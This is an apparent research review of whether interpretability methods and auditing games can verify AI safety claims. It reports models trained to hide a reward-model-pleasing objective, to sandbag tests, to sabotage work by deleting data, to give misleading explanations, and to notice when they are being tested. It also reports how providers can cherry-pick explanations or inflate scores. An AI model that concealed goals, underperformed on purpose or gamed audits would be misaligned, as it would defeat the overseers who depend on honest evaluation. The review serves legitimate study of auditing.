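Wu and colleagues also found that some very bad faithfulness scores are harmless. The score divides the circuit's effect by the model's, so it can become very large when the model's effect is tiny. If the model's effect on one sentence is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the faithfulness score is 2,100%, although the effects differ by only 0.2.

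Changes of wording are a harder problem. When GPT-2 small had to choose between singular and plural verbs, its circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence pattern, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. In one case, a circuit that promoted plural verbs in one sentence promoted singular verbs when the researchers patched it in another. Wu and colleagues conclude that nobody may ever find a complete circuit for a task, because people can word the task in endless ways. Models trained to use fewer connections had the same problem.

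Méloux and colleagues reported a much higher overlap of 0.80 when they paraphrased prompts. But they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual sentences, and averaging may hide differences between wordings. This matters for safety reports because a developer may find the circuit that makes a model refuse a dangerous request, but the model might rely on a different circuit when somebody words the request differently.

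### Random networks as a control

If a method finds a convincing explanation in an untrained network, its findings in a trained network need further checking. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis linked parts of the salmon's brain to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for chance matches.

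Interpretability has had similar results. Besides the saliency maps that survived scrambling and the flexible alignment maps that fitted untrained models, the paper lists sparse autoencoders that found sensible-looking features in random networks. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes a related risk, that choosing which parts of a network to keep can produce a working circuit the original model never used. Earlier researchers had reached good performance on image tasks this way, even with a random network.

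The remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to run the whole analysis again on randomised copies of the model. If b of B copies score at least as well as the real model, then

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 copies matches the real model, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual limit of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to probes. In BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but never did significantly better than probes on random copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. Probes for the locations of places in Pythia-160m succeeded more clearly. The model's input representations of place names already carried a good deal of geographical information, which random layers degraded. Probes on the trained model's final layers did much better than probes on the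 random ones.

Despite these results, BERT's layers may still contain information about sentiment. A random network preserves much of its input, so a probe can detect the word "awful" whether or not the model has learned anything about opinions. The model's own contribution is the difference between its score and the random copies' score.

A company can still use a probe that fails this test to flag deceptive responses, but it can't cite the probe as evidence that the model represents its own deception. Passing the test is weak evidence for a safety report, because models with and without a backdoor would both differ from a random network.

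### When published accounts conflict

Researchers have already published incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. Lan and colleagues describe two papers, by Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024, about how neural networks learn group operations, which are algebraic rules for combining two elements to get a third. Both papers passed peer review and looked credible, but they reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism. In 2025 a third paper brought the two accounts into a single framework. Each was partly right, and differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare directly.

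This case is more encouraging than Mahale's flip rate, because further work resolved the conflict. But that took until 2025, and the networks were toy models that anyone could study. A regulator with only the 2023 account would have had a peer-reviewed explanation and no sign that it was incomplete.

Lan and colleagues propose continuous review to catch such problems sooner. Researchers would use a shared platform to post failed replications, small corrections and unfinished experiments, which now tend to get lost in private messages and online discussions. Anyone could comment on a claim, even long after publication. The platform would record which experiments and assumptions each claim rests on, and warn people following the claim if one of them failed. Over time, practices that held up could become guidelines for professional auditors. Biologists did something comparable in 2001, when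 they agreed on the minimum information researchers must report about experiments measuring gene activity.

They discuss the objection that if an intervention steers a model well, nobody needs to audit the explanation. They answer that someone still has to define "well" and check whether the benchmark resembles real use. They also expect complaints that standards would stifle a young field, and want to keep the requirements minimal and easy to revise.

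The proposed platform has yet to attract users, as they acknowledge, and checking other people's work brings researchers little credit. They hope that public profiles listing each person's reviews and replications would help. Even with many users, the platform would do little to help check a report on a commercial model unless the company gave reviewers enough access to repeat the analysis with their own settings.

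## Explanations chosen or shaped by the party under examination

Mahale's simulated analysts had nothing to gain from any particular result. But a company that files a circuit-level report usually wants it to be reassuring, and can run several analyses before choosing which to submit. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that explanations produced under these conditions cannot achieve what lawmakers want from them.

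"Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts" distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial contexts. When engineers debug their own model, those who produce an explanation and those who use it all want it to be right. When a bank refuses a loan, it doesn't want to give the applicant grounds for a discrimination complaint. By this reasoning, a circuit could be good evidence for the developer's own engineers and much weaker evidence in a filing to a regulator.

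### What the provider controls

Bordt and colleagues study post-hoc explanations, which a separate algorithm produces after a model has made its decision. Some come from attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP, which can score each entry in a loan application. Others are counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision, such as an extra €10,000 of income. The provider of the explanation can influence either kind through several choices:

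- **The method and its settings.** Four methods gave markedly different accounts of the same prediction about one person's income. In a common credit dataset, each applicant had more than 100 possible counterfactual explanations.
- **The model.** Two models trained on the same diabetes data made the same prediction for 94% of test cases, but the explanations could differ even where the predictions matched.
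- **The reference data.** SHAP compares an applicant with a set of other people. In a toy example with two groups, comparing the applicant with everyone instead of with one group moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other.

An examiner who suspects that an explanation was chosen for a biased reason has no correct explanation to compare it with. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no unique "true" amount by which income contributed to a refusal, because every attribution method makes its own assumptions about what counts as a contribution. Even with all the code and data, an examiner can rule out unreasonable methods but can't show that one reasonable method is more correct than another. The explanations may also look normal when the model is useless. On a breast cancer dataset, SHAP's explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from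 its explanations of a model trained on random labels.

The claim that no correct answer exists is convincing for attribution scores but less so for counterfactual explanations. Anyone who can query the bank's model can test whether a counterfactual explanation is true by adding €10,000 to the applicant's income and seeing whether the decision changes. Two methods that measure different things can also both be right. Bordt and colleagues accept that their four methods measure different aspects of the model, but say this supports their argument, because the provider chooses which aspect the applicant hears about.

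Providers can go further and shape the model itself. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reports that researchers have built models that made discriminatory decisions but whose attribution explanations looked fair. But a provider that can choose among many accurate explanations of an ordinary model may not need to build one like this.

### Choosing among accurate explanations

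Data scientists often have to choose between explanations that disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Almost all of them routinely applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

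Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods and found that the amount of disagreement varied. On a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than 10% of the top words in the same positions. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

They also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. This makes biased selection hard to recognise, because an outsider can't easily tell a bank that picks whichever method makes it look best from a data scientist who simply likes SHAP.

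Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, give the example of a model that refused a person credit. One algorithm's counterfactual explanation changed only the entry for a bank account. Another changed only the entry for other investments, and a third changed all 14 entries, including sex. A provider could switch between algorithms, adjust their settings, or rerun one with a random component until it produced a convenient explanation. Each explanation would still be technically correct. Goethals and colleagues suggest that a provider might do this to avoid liability, promote its own beliefs or increase its profits.

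*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an outsider could catch the provider cherry-picking. The paper starts from the full set of explanations that the provider's models and methods could produce for a case, together with a rule for ranking them. An explanation is cherry-picked if it isn't the one the rule ranks highest. This definition covers any departure from the procedure, whether the provider returns a lower-ranked explanation by mistake or on purpose.

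The definition works only if the auditor knows the real rule, and a provider can choose a rule after seeing the results. In one of their examples, a 30-year-old woman earning €25,000 in a temporary job is refused a loan. These are two of the explanations available to the lender:

| Change that would have won approval | Number of changes | Distance from the real application |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €28,000, and male | 2 | 1.044 |
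| Income of €26,000, a permanent job, and aged 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

If the rule is to change as few entries as possible, the explanation that mentions gender is best. If the rule is to stay as close as possible to the real application, with income and age rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the other explanation is slightly better. Both rules are standard, so a lender that wants to hide the role of gender can announce the second rule, and its choice will appear to follow that rule exactly.

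### How much access an auditor needs

Hinns and colleagues experimented with a model that predicts income from census records. The simulated provider avoided any explanation that involved sex, relationship or marital status. The researchers considered auditors with three levels of access.

The auditor with full access received the model, the code, every setting, the random seeds (which fix a program's random choices) and the stated ranking rule. If the provider claimed to minimise distance, the auditor could rerun the procedure and find better explanations that the provider had passed over. If the provider claimed to minimise the number of changes, many explanations tied, so whether the auditor found better ones depended on how many cases it checked. The first 10 cases had none, but eight of the first 100 did.

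At that 8% rate, an auditor who checks 10 random cases has a 43% chance of missing the problem (0.92¹⁰). The auditor would need to check 36 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one discrepancy. Checking that many is practical for loan decisions, where a computer can generate thousands of explanations, but a developer might submit only one or two circuits.

An auditor with partial access might have the code but not the seeds. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each with one honest run and one that avoided the sensitive entries. In 25 pairs, the cherry-picked explanations needed fewer changes on average than the honest ones, so they looked better. Random variation between runs was often larger than the effect of cherry-picking, and switching methods made a bigger difference still. An auditor therefore can't assume that cherry-picked explanations will be worse.

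Some auditors see only the explanations, for example when rejected applicants pool their letters. Hinns and colleagues consider detection infeasible for these auditors in almost all realistic conditions. One exception is when a provider claims to use a very simple model but gives explanations that no such model could produce.

Even with full access, rerunning the stated procedure cannot reveal what else the provider tried and left out. Hinns and colleagues therefore trust rules set beforehand more than detection afterwards. They want regulators to agree on standard methods and ranking rules for each field, and providers to fix their random seeds in advance and disclose how much computing they used.

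Bordt and colleagues would advise the auditor simply to ignore the explanations. An auditor who can query the lender's model can change "female" to "male" on a few thousand applications and count how many decisions change. This would expose the discrimination without the auditor having to work out how the lender chose its explanations. They insist that the examiner, not the company, should design and run such tests.

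### Better scores for the same explanations

Requiring a minimum score for the quality of an explanation may not help regulators avoid these disputes, because a score can rise without any improvement in the explanation. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) found this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. The title refers to the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

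One of the scores they studied is comprehensiveness, a version of which Mahale used for circuits. Suppose a model is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and an explanation highlights the words that supposedly mattered most. If deleting those words reduces the model's confidence to 40%, the score is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. A high score is supposed to mean that the explanation found the important words.

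But a review with its key words missing doesn't look like an ordinary review, so a model's behaviour on such fragments can change without affecting its behaviour on ordinary reviews. Hsia and colleagues altered only the responses to the fragments. For one attribution method, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and highlighted words for the original reviews had not changed. When they highlighted words at random, the score rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that the best genuine method had scored without the alteration.

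Hsia and colleagues deliberately altered these small text classifiers to expose the weakness of the scores, so their result doesn't suggest that high scores usually arise this way. But a regulator who sets a minimum score also needs to check how the model behaves on the edited inputs used to calculate it.

### What the auditor knows and the company doesn't

An auditor can also use information that the company lacks. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) consider a platform that gives an auditor fairer answers than it gives its users. They propose that the auditor collect examples with known correct answers from an independent source, then check whether the platform's audit answers contain more errors than a competent model should make.

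Auditors have to keep their test examples secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a platform that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest. This is a reason not to base audits on public test sets, although they are convenient for everyone.

The defence works best on easy tasks. If all competent models get 5–7% of answers wrong, a platform that gets 12% wrong during an audit will look suspicious. If competent models range from 15% to 25%, an extra five points may go unnoticed. In simulated audits with up to 5,000 examples, the unfairness a platform could hide fell to about zero when the task was recognising smiles in photographs of celebrities. For the other tasks, which included predicting whether people had jobs, a platform could still hide some unfairness even from the largest audits.

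These experiments concern altered answers, not altered explanations, but part of the defence also applies to interpretability. A verifier can test a developer's circuit or probe on prompts the developer has never seen. Anyone can label a photograph of a smile, but a verifier rarely has an independent record of which circuit a model actually uses, so it is harder to know what the result should be.

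### From loan decisions to circuits

Most of this evidence comes from small models that classify table entries, short texts or photographs, and much of it comes from explanation methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers who study circuits can also examine and change the model's internals, which takes away some of the provider's freedom to shape the explanation. If a company reports that disabling an attention head lowers the logit difference by 0.7, a reviewer with the weights can disable the head and check. The reviewer can also repeat the analysis on a randomised copy of the model.

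This protection depends on the reviewer having the model's weights. A regulator who receives only a circuit diagram and a faithfulness score is in much the same position as the rejected applicants who had only their letters.

Even a reviewer with access to the weights relies on the company's choices of task, data, metric and threshold. The task matters most, because no test of a circuit can show that the company should have studied a different behaviour. The test settings also affect the score. When Miller and colleagues retested the Mary and John circuit by switching off individual connections instead of whole heads, the median score was well over 100%, against 87% in the original study. The score also rose when they averaged over a larger set of corrupted prompts, or when they calculated a percentage for each sentence before taking the mean.

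A company could try reasonable methods until one gave a score close to 100%. Picking the highest of these scores wouldn't work, because a score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does, and a careful reader would count that as a mismatch. An average near 100% can also hide large errors in both directions. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

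Some of these settings change what is being tested. Miller and colleagues explain that replacing activations with zeros tests for a circuit that includes the components for predicting that a name comes next. Replacing them with averages leaves those components working and tests only how the model selects between names. Neither method is wrong, so there is no single correct choice. Bordt and colleagues describe much the same difficulty with attribution methods.

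The choice of prompts can hide a mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that when datasets mixed two tasks that a language model handles by different mechanisms, existing methods returned a single circuit. A circuit that merges two mechanisms can still be highly faithful. Suppose a model refuses blunt requests for weapon designs by one mechanism and politely disguised requests by another, less reliable one. A developer that pooled both kinds of request could report one faithful "refusal circuit", and the score would not reveal the weaker mechanism. The paper proposes sorting the prompts into groups that the model seems to process in the same way, then looking for a circuit in each group.

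Hsia and colleagues' result is less certain to apply to circuits. Tests of a circuit's faithfulness also put the model into unusual states, especially when researchers replace activations with zeros or random noise. Replacing them with averages or with values from similar prompts keeps the activity closer to normal. A developer might be able to raise a circuit's score by changing how the model behaves in the unusual states, but this is an inference from results on text classifiers.

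The advice to ignore explanations and query the model does not transfer well to language models. An auditor can submit any application to a lender's model and see the decision, but a language model may recognise the test, as Santos-Grueiro's example did, so its outputs may not settle the matter. The advice is still right that the verifier should choose what to test. If the verifier picks the behaviour, writes the prompts in private and fixes the metric and threshold before anyone sees a result, the developer has far less room to select a favourable analysis.

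As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether reviewers of large language models can tell a circuit chosen to reassure them from one chosen for accuracy. Miller and colleagues and Mahale varied the settings of circuit analyses, but they studied small models, and none of their analysts stood to gain from a particular answer. Researchers could run a direct test by paying one team to find the most reassuring defensible circuit in a model and another to find the most accurate one, then asking reviewers with different levels of access to identify which team wrote each report.

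## Blind tests of whether looking inside helps an auditor

An experiment like that needs organisers who know the right answer. Auditing games already work this way: the organisers plant a flaw in a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. These games are the best available evidence on whether interpretability can be more than a ritual.

An auditor's success is evidence for interpretability only if similar auditors do worse without access to the model's internals. The organisers also need to include some models without flaws, because an auditor who called every model flawed would never miss a flaw. Few published auditing games meet both conditions.

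### The 2025 game and its replays

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025, using a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. The objective was to please the reward model, a program that scores answers during training in place of human judges. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The model first learned from synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These included a liking for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor had to discover both the odd behaviour and the motive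 behind it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026) that four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. This appears to be the exercise Amodei described, in which interpretability tools helped some of the successful teams. But four attempts are too few to measure how much any tool contributed, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the test blind.

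AI agents can replay the game as often as researchers like. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time. The success rate rose to 42% when a second process pooled the findings of many agents. Interpretability tools and training-data search were both key to winning. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

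In these replays, the internals helped mainly by leading the agent to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could win when their sparse autoencoder was trained on the invented Oxford documents, but failed when it was trained on other text. They worry that the autoencoder was acting as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. An auditor of a commercial model might not have the training data, and a flaw might not come from any particular document.

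They therefore built a tool that doesn't depend on those documents. A natural language autoencoder uses two copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding it accurately. The researchers trained the tool on general text, but both copies started from the flawed model's weights, so they had already learned from the Oxford documents.

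In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without the training data found a model's hidden motive 12–15% of the time when they had a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words. Without it, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. A successful agent typically got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the descriptions of its activity and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". This is probably the clearest case of internal evidence revealing a motive that the model concealed in conversation.

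Even so, at least 85% of these attempts failed. The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined, as descriptions of a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from internals, which they thought the old scheme undervalued. That seems reasonable, since the old scheme favoured proof from training data, but the results are not directly comparable with the earlier 13%.

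When agents had only the early training data, which contained the Oxford documents, they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The new tool added nothing in that case. An auditor who can get the relevant training data may therefore learn more from a text search than from examining the model's internals.

### Games that include healthy models

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners made their auditors' task harder by including healthy models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three healthy ones, and could give any of them harmless quirks to confuse the auditors.

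The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three healthy models as sandbagging. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and they classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

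The probes did better than the methods that relied on outputs. They indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tasks but also raised false alarms on healthy models, and the auditors couldn't tell which signals to trust. Training a model on a single correct answer always brought back the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved healthy models too. A developer could therefore remove this kind of sandbagging without knowing which models had it.

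One team of auditors and a handful of models are too few to establish a general success rate. The organisers also built the models to defeat the auditors, which is closer to what a dishonest developer would do than to an ordinary training accident. Still, the game shows that a correct internal signal doesn't help auditors who can't tell it from a false alarm.

Auditors did much better with models that made no effort to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign ones. An automated auditor tested the models in about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to read the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly from their behaviour, without using their internals. The automated auditor's own summaries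 and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because its averages hid the incriminating conversations.

Auditors can already detect overt sabotage very well without looking inside the model. Internal evidence could help more when a model conceals its flaw, but the auditors in Taylor and colleagues' game failed in those cases.

### From evidence to the right answer

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools across many flaws. They started with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and planted 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with either example conversations or 40,000 synthetic documents describing it. They then trained the models, at two strengths, not to admit to the behaviour, for a total of 56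 models.

The auditor was an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using any internals. A helper model wrote the openings of many different texts, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Two other tools that automated the questioning scored 53.2% and 51.6%.

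Five tools used internals. One was a sparse autoencoder, and another was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The logit lens estimates which word the model favours partway through its layers. The other two used steering, which pushes the model's activity in a chosen direction, such as towards honesty. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

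| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against admitting it | Effect of adding an internal tool to chat |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Little change, at about 34% |
| Synthetic documents | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

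A tool can do harm by distracting the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. With this tool, the agent's overall success rate dropped to 22.3%.

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between producing useful evidence and reaching the right answer. In one case, the planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder picked out features related to competitive programming, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. The gap also appeared with evidence from conversations. Summaries described a model that grew more and more enthusiastic, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

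Internal tools did sometimes lead the agent to the answer. One group of models had learned to be sceptical about proposed AI regulations. On one of these models, the agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with the autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. But it succeeded 15 times with each of two tools that didn't use internals, so looking inside the model wasn't necessary.

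AuditBench does not measure false alarms, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour. Allowing ten guesses also makes the task easier than a real audit, where an auditor who named ten possible flaws would have to say which was real. The agent was a small model by 2026 standards. A more capable one might make better use of internal evidence, but it would probably also ask better questions in conversation.

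### When the model's own explanation is false

A tool that looks inside a model can appear to succeed even when asking the model would have worked as well. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando* by varying whether a model would explain itself. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to use ten facts to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. Each copy's hidden rule depended on one to four of the facts.

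A third of the copies learned to explain their real rule, and another third had no training in explanation. The rest learned to give a confident explanation based on facts that played no part in the rule. An AI auditor saw ten decisions from each copy, sometimes with the output of one tool, and predicted the copy's decisions in 90 other cases. The table gives its average accuracy:

| Given to the auditor besides the ten decisions | Truthful explanations | No training in explanation | Misleading explanations |
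|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| A sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

When the explanations were truthful, reading them helped more than any internal tool. When they were absent or misleading, relevance patching, an attribution method applied here to the ten facts, was the best tool and improved accuracy by about four or five percentage points. The autoencoder and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit, although a circuit is the evidence companies would be most likely to put in a circuit-level report.

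Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any internal tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here Y is the model's decision on a new case X, D is the record of earlier decisions, V is the model's explanation and W is the tool's output. I measures how much information W adds about Y beyond what X, D and V already provide. This gain can be zero even when the tool's output looks detailed.

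They also examined what the tools were measuring. Whether a fact was in the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but at most 2.3% for the methods that didn't use gradients. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored, so a fact such as a car's colour could score highly whether or not the model used it.

Relevance patching also identified which facts mattered much better than its accuracy suggests. For models with no training in explanation, it scored 78.4% on a combined measure of missed and wrongly named facts, where 100% is perfect. An auditor with only the ten decisions scored 61.6%. The auditor often knew which facts the model used but not the exact thresholds, such as how old a car had to be before the model rejected it.

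These gains are real but modest for such a simple task. A program given the general form of the rules scored 77.1% without internal access by searching for rules that fitted the ten decisions. An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the auditor, but beat relevance patching by only one or two points. Zhong and colleagues regard these results as a warning about harder audits, though tools that work poorly on a small model with artificial rules might work better elsewhere.

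### Predicting behaviour nobody planted

A good explanation should help someone predict what a model will do when circumstances change. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used this standard in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026) to test interpretability tools on behaviour that no one had planted.

They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an investigator model look for surprising behaviour. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short program would produce. When the investigator renamed two of the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", without changing what the program did, only one of 30 responses made the mistake. The original names had evidently misled Gemma.

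A separate AI predictor then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that a proposed edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was 15 points or less. The researchers scored the predictor by AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher probability than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

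| What the predictor could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Conversation and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

None of the internal tools helped Anthropic's Opus 4.8 make better predictions across 1,294 cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 didn't benefit either, and the natural language autoencoder reduced the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.793 to 0.654.

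The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. When that part of the prompt did cause the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated this in only 0.6% of cases. In one failure, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a streamer, so Gemma copied "xqc" from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The tool's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

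This study did not test patching or steering, because changing the model's internals would have been too close to running the experiment that the predictor had to forecast. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that explaining causes may require access to circuits or weights, so an analysis like Wang and colleagues' might do better. They also chose behaviours that a change to the prompt could explain, which an auditor can investigate without interpretability. The result is still a bad sign for harder cases, where an auditor cannot check the tool with such an experiment.

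### Detection rates for probes and autoencoders

Probes have produced some of the best results for internal evidence. Seth and Sankarapu, for example, cited detection rates of 95–99% at a 1% false-alarm rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents using software tools under pressure and found much lower detection rates.

The probes read the internal activity of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the agents' records, not the internals of the agents themselves, which ran on Gemini. The probe for falsified information had a high AUROC, 0.979. But when the researchers set its threshold to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. When they set it to flag 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

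AUROC averages performance over every possible threshold, including many that would flag too many honest responses to be practical. A company that monitors a million honest responses a day would get 10,000 false alarms even if it flagged only 1% of them. A report that gives an AUROC of 0.979 but omits the detection rate can therefore mislead readers even when its numbers are correct.

Sparse autoencoders have a weaker record than probes. In 2025, Google DeepMind found that they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. That finding came from a single type of task, but the 2026 results have mostly extended it. Autoencoders gave little benefit in AuditBench and none in Pando or the prediction study, and they did not reliably help agents in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' replays of the 2025 game. The agent that discovered a model's scepticism about AI regulation is an exception.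 Autoencoders can evidently suggest a useful lead, but these tests give little reason to rely on them to find a flaw.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. Researchers usually add them with a short period of extra training on one subject, which tends to leave a clear trace in the model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that the changes are so concentrated that an auditor can isolate the planted behaviour by keeping only the main direction of change in the weights. To do this, the auditor needs a copy of the model from before the extra training.

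Planted flaws can also put concepts into a model's activity that have nothing to do with the prompt. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes a model trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and an activation oracle could recover the word from the model's activity. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a successful strategy is to look for concepts that are active but appear nowhere in the conversation. This doesn't work when the cause is in the prompt, as it was with the misleading parameter names, because nothing looks out of place. They suggest this is why their tools succeeded in auditing games but failed on natural behaviour.

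Organisers of blind tests often train their models to conceal the planted flaw, which may make it harder to find than a natural one. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models were trained directly to underperform, so they had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that developed the habit by itself might reveal its plan in its written reasoning, but it might also adapt to the auditors' methods and be harder to catch.

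Small differences in how researchers plant a flaw also change the results a lot. When researchers planted behaviours with documents and gave the models the weaker training against admitting them, the best tool in AuditBench found 86.6% of them. No tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points when researchers used conversations and the stronger training instead. Nobody knows which kind of planted flaw most resembles a natural one, so a developer can't assume its success rate in a game will carry over to its own products.

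Anthropic has used the natural language autoencoder on at least one flaw that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts were in English but the responses were still in the original language.

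Karvonen and colleagues checked whether anyone needed the tool to think of that explanation. They described the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked each ten times for its five best guesses about the cause. The correct cause was among the first three guesses in all ten of one model's attempts and six of the other's. The tool may still have helped researchers choose between explanations, but that is different from discovering a cause nobody would have suspected.

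Some natural properties have no correct answer to check against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude suspected it was being tested without saying so. They compared tests with real use, made the prompts more realistic, and steered the model's activity towards or away from awareness of testing. The tool's measurements generally moved in the expected direction each time. According to Anthropic, the measurements indicated awareness on 26% of the problems in a popular coding test, but in less than 1% of real conversations.

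These checks support comparisons between tests, but a reading of 26% does not mean the model was suspicious exactly 26% of the time. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the tool detected suspicion less often than the model stated it openly.

### Why a discovery is worth more than a clean result

An auditor who finds a flaw can usually confirm it by testing the model's behaviour. In one replay of the 2025 game, an agent using an interpretability tool hypothesised that the model recommended bottled water too often. It then questioned the model, and the answers confirmed the hypothesis. A tool's low success rate doesn't cast doubt on a flaw confirmed this way, so even a tool that succeeds 15% of the time is worth using if the developer can afford it.

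Auditors do need to confirm the lead. Taylor and colleagues' auditors had reasons to suspect all three healthy models and were wrong each time. An unexplained signal from a probe is a reason to investigate further, but it is much weaker evidence than a behaviour that others can reproduce.

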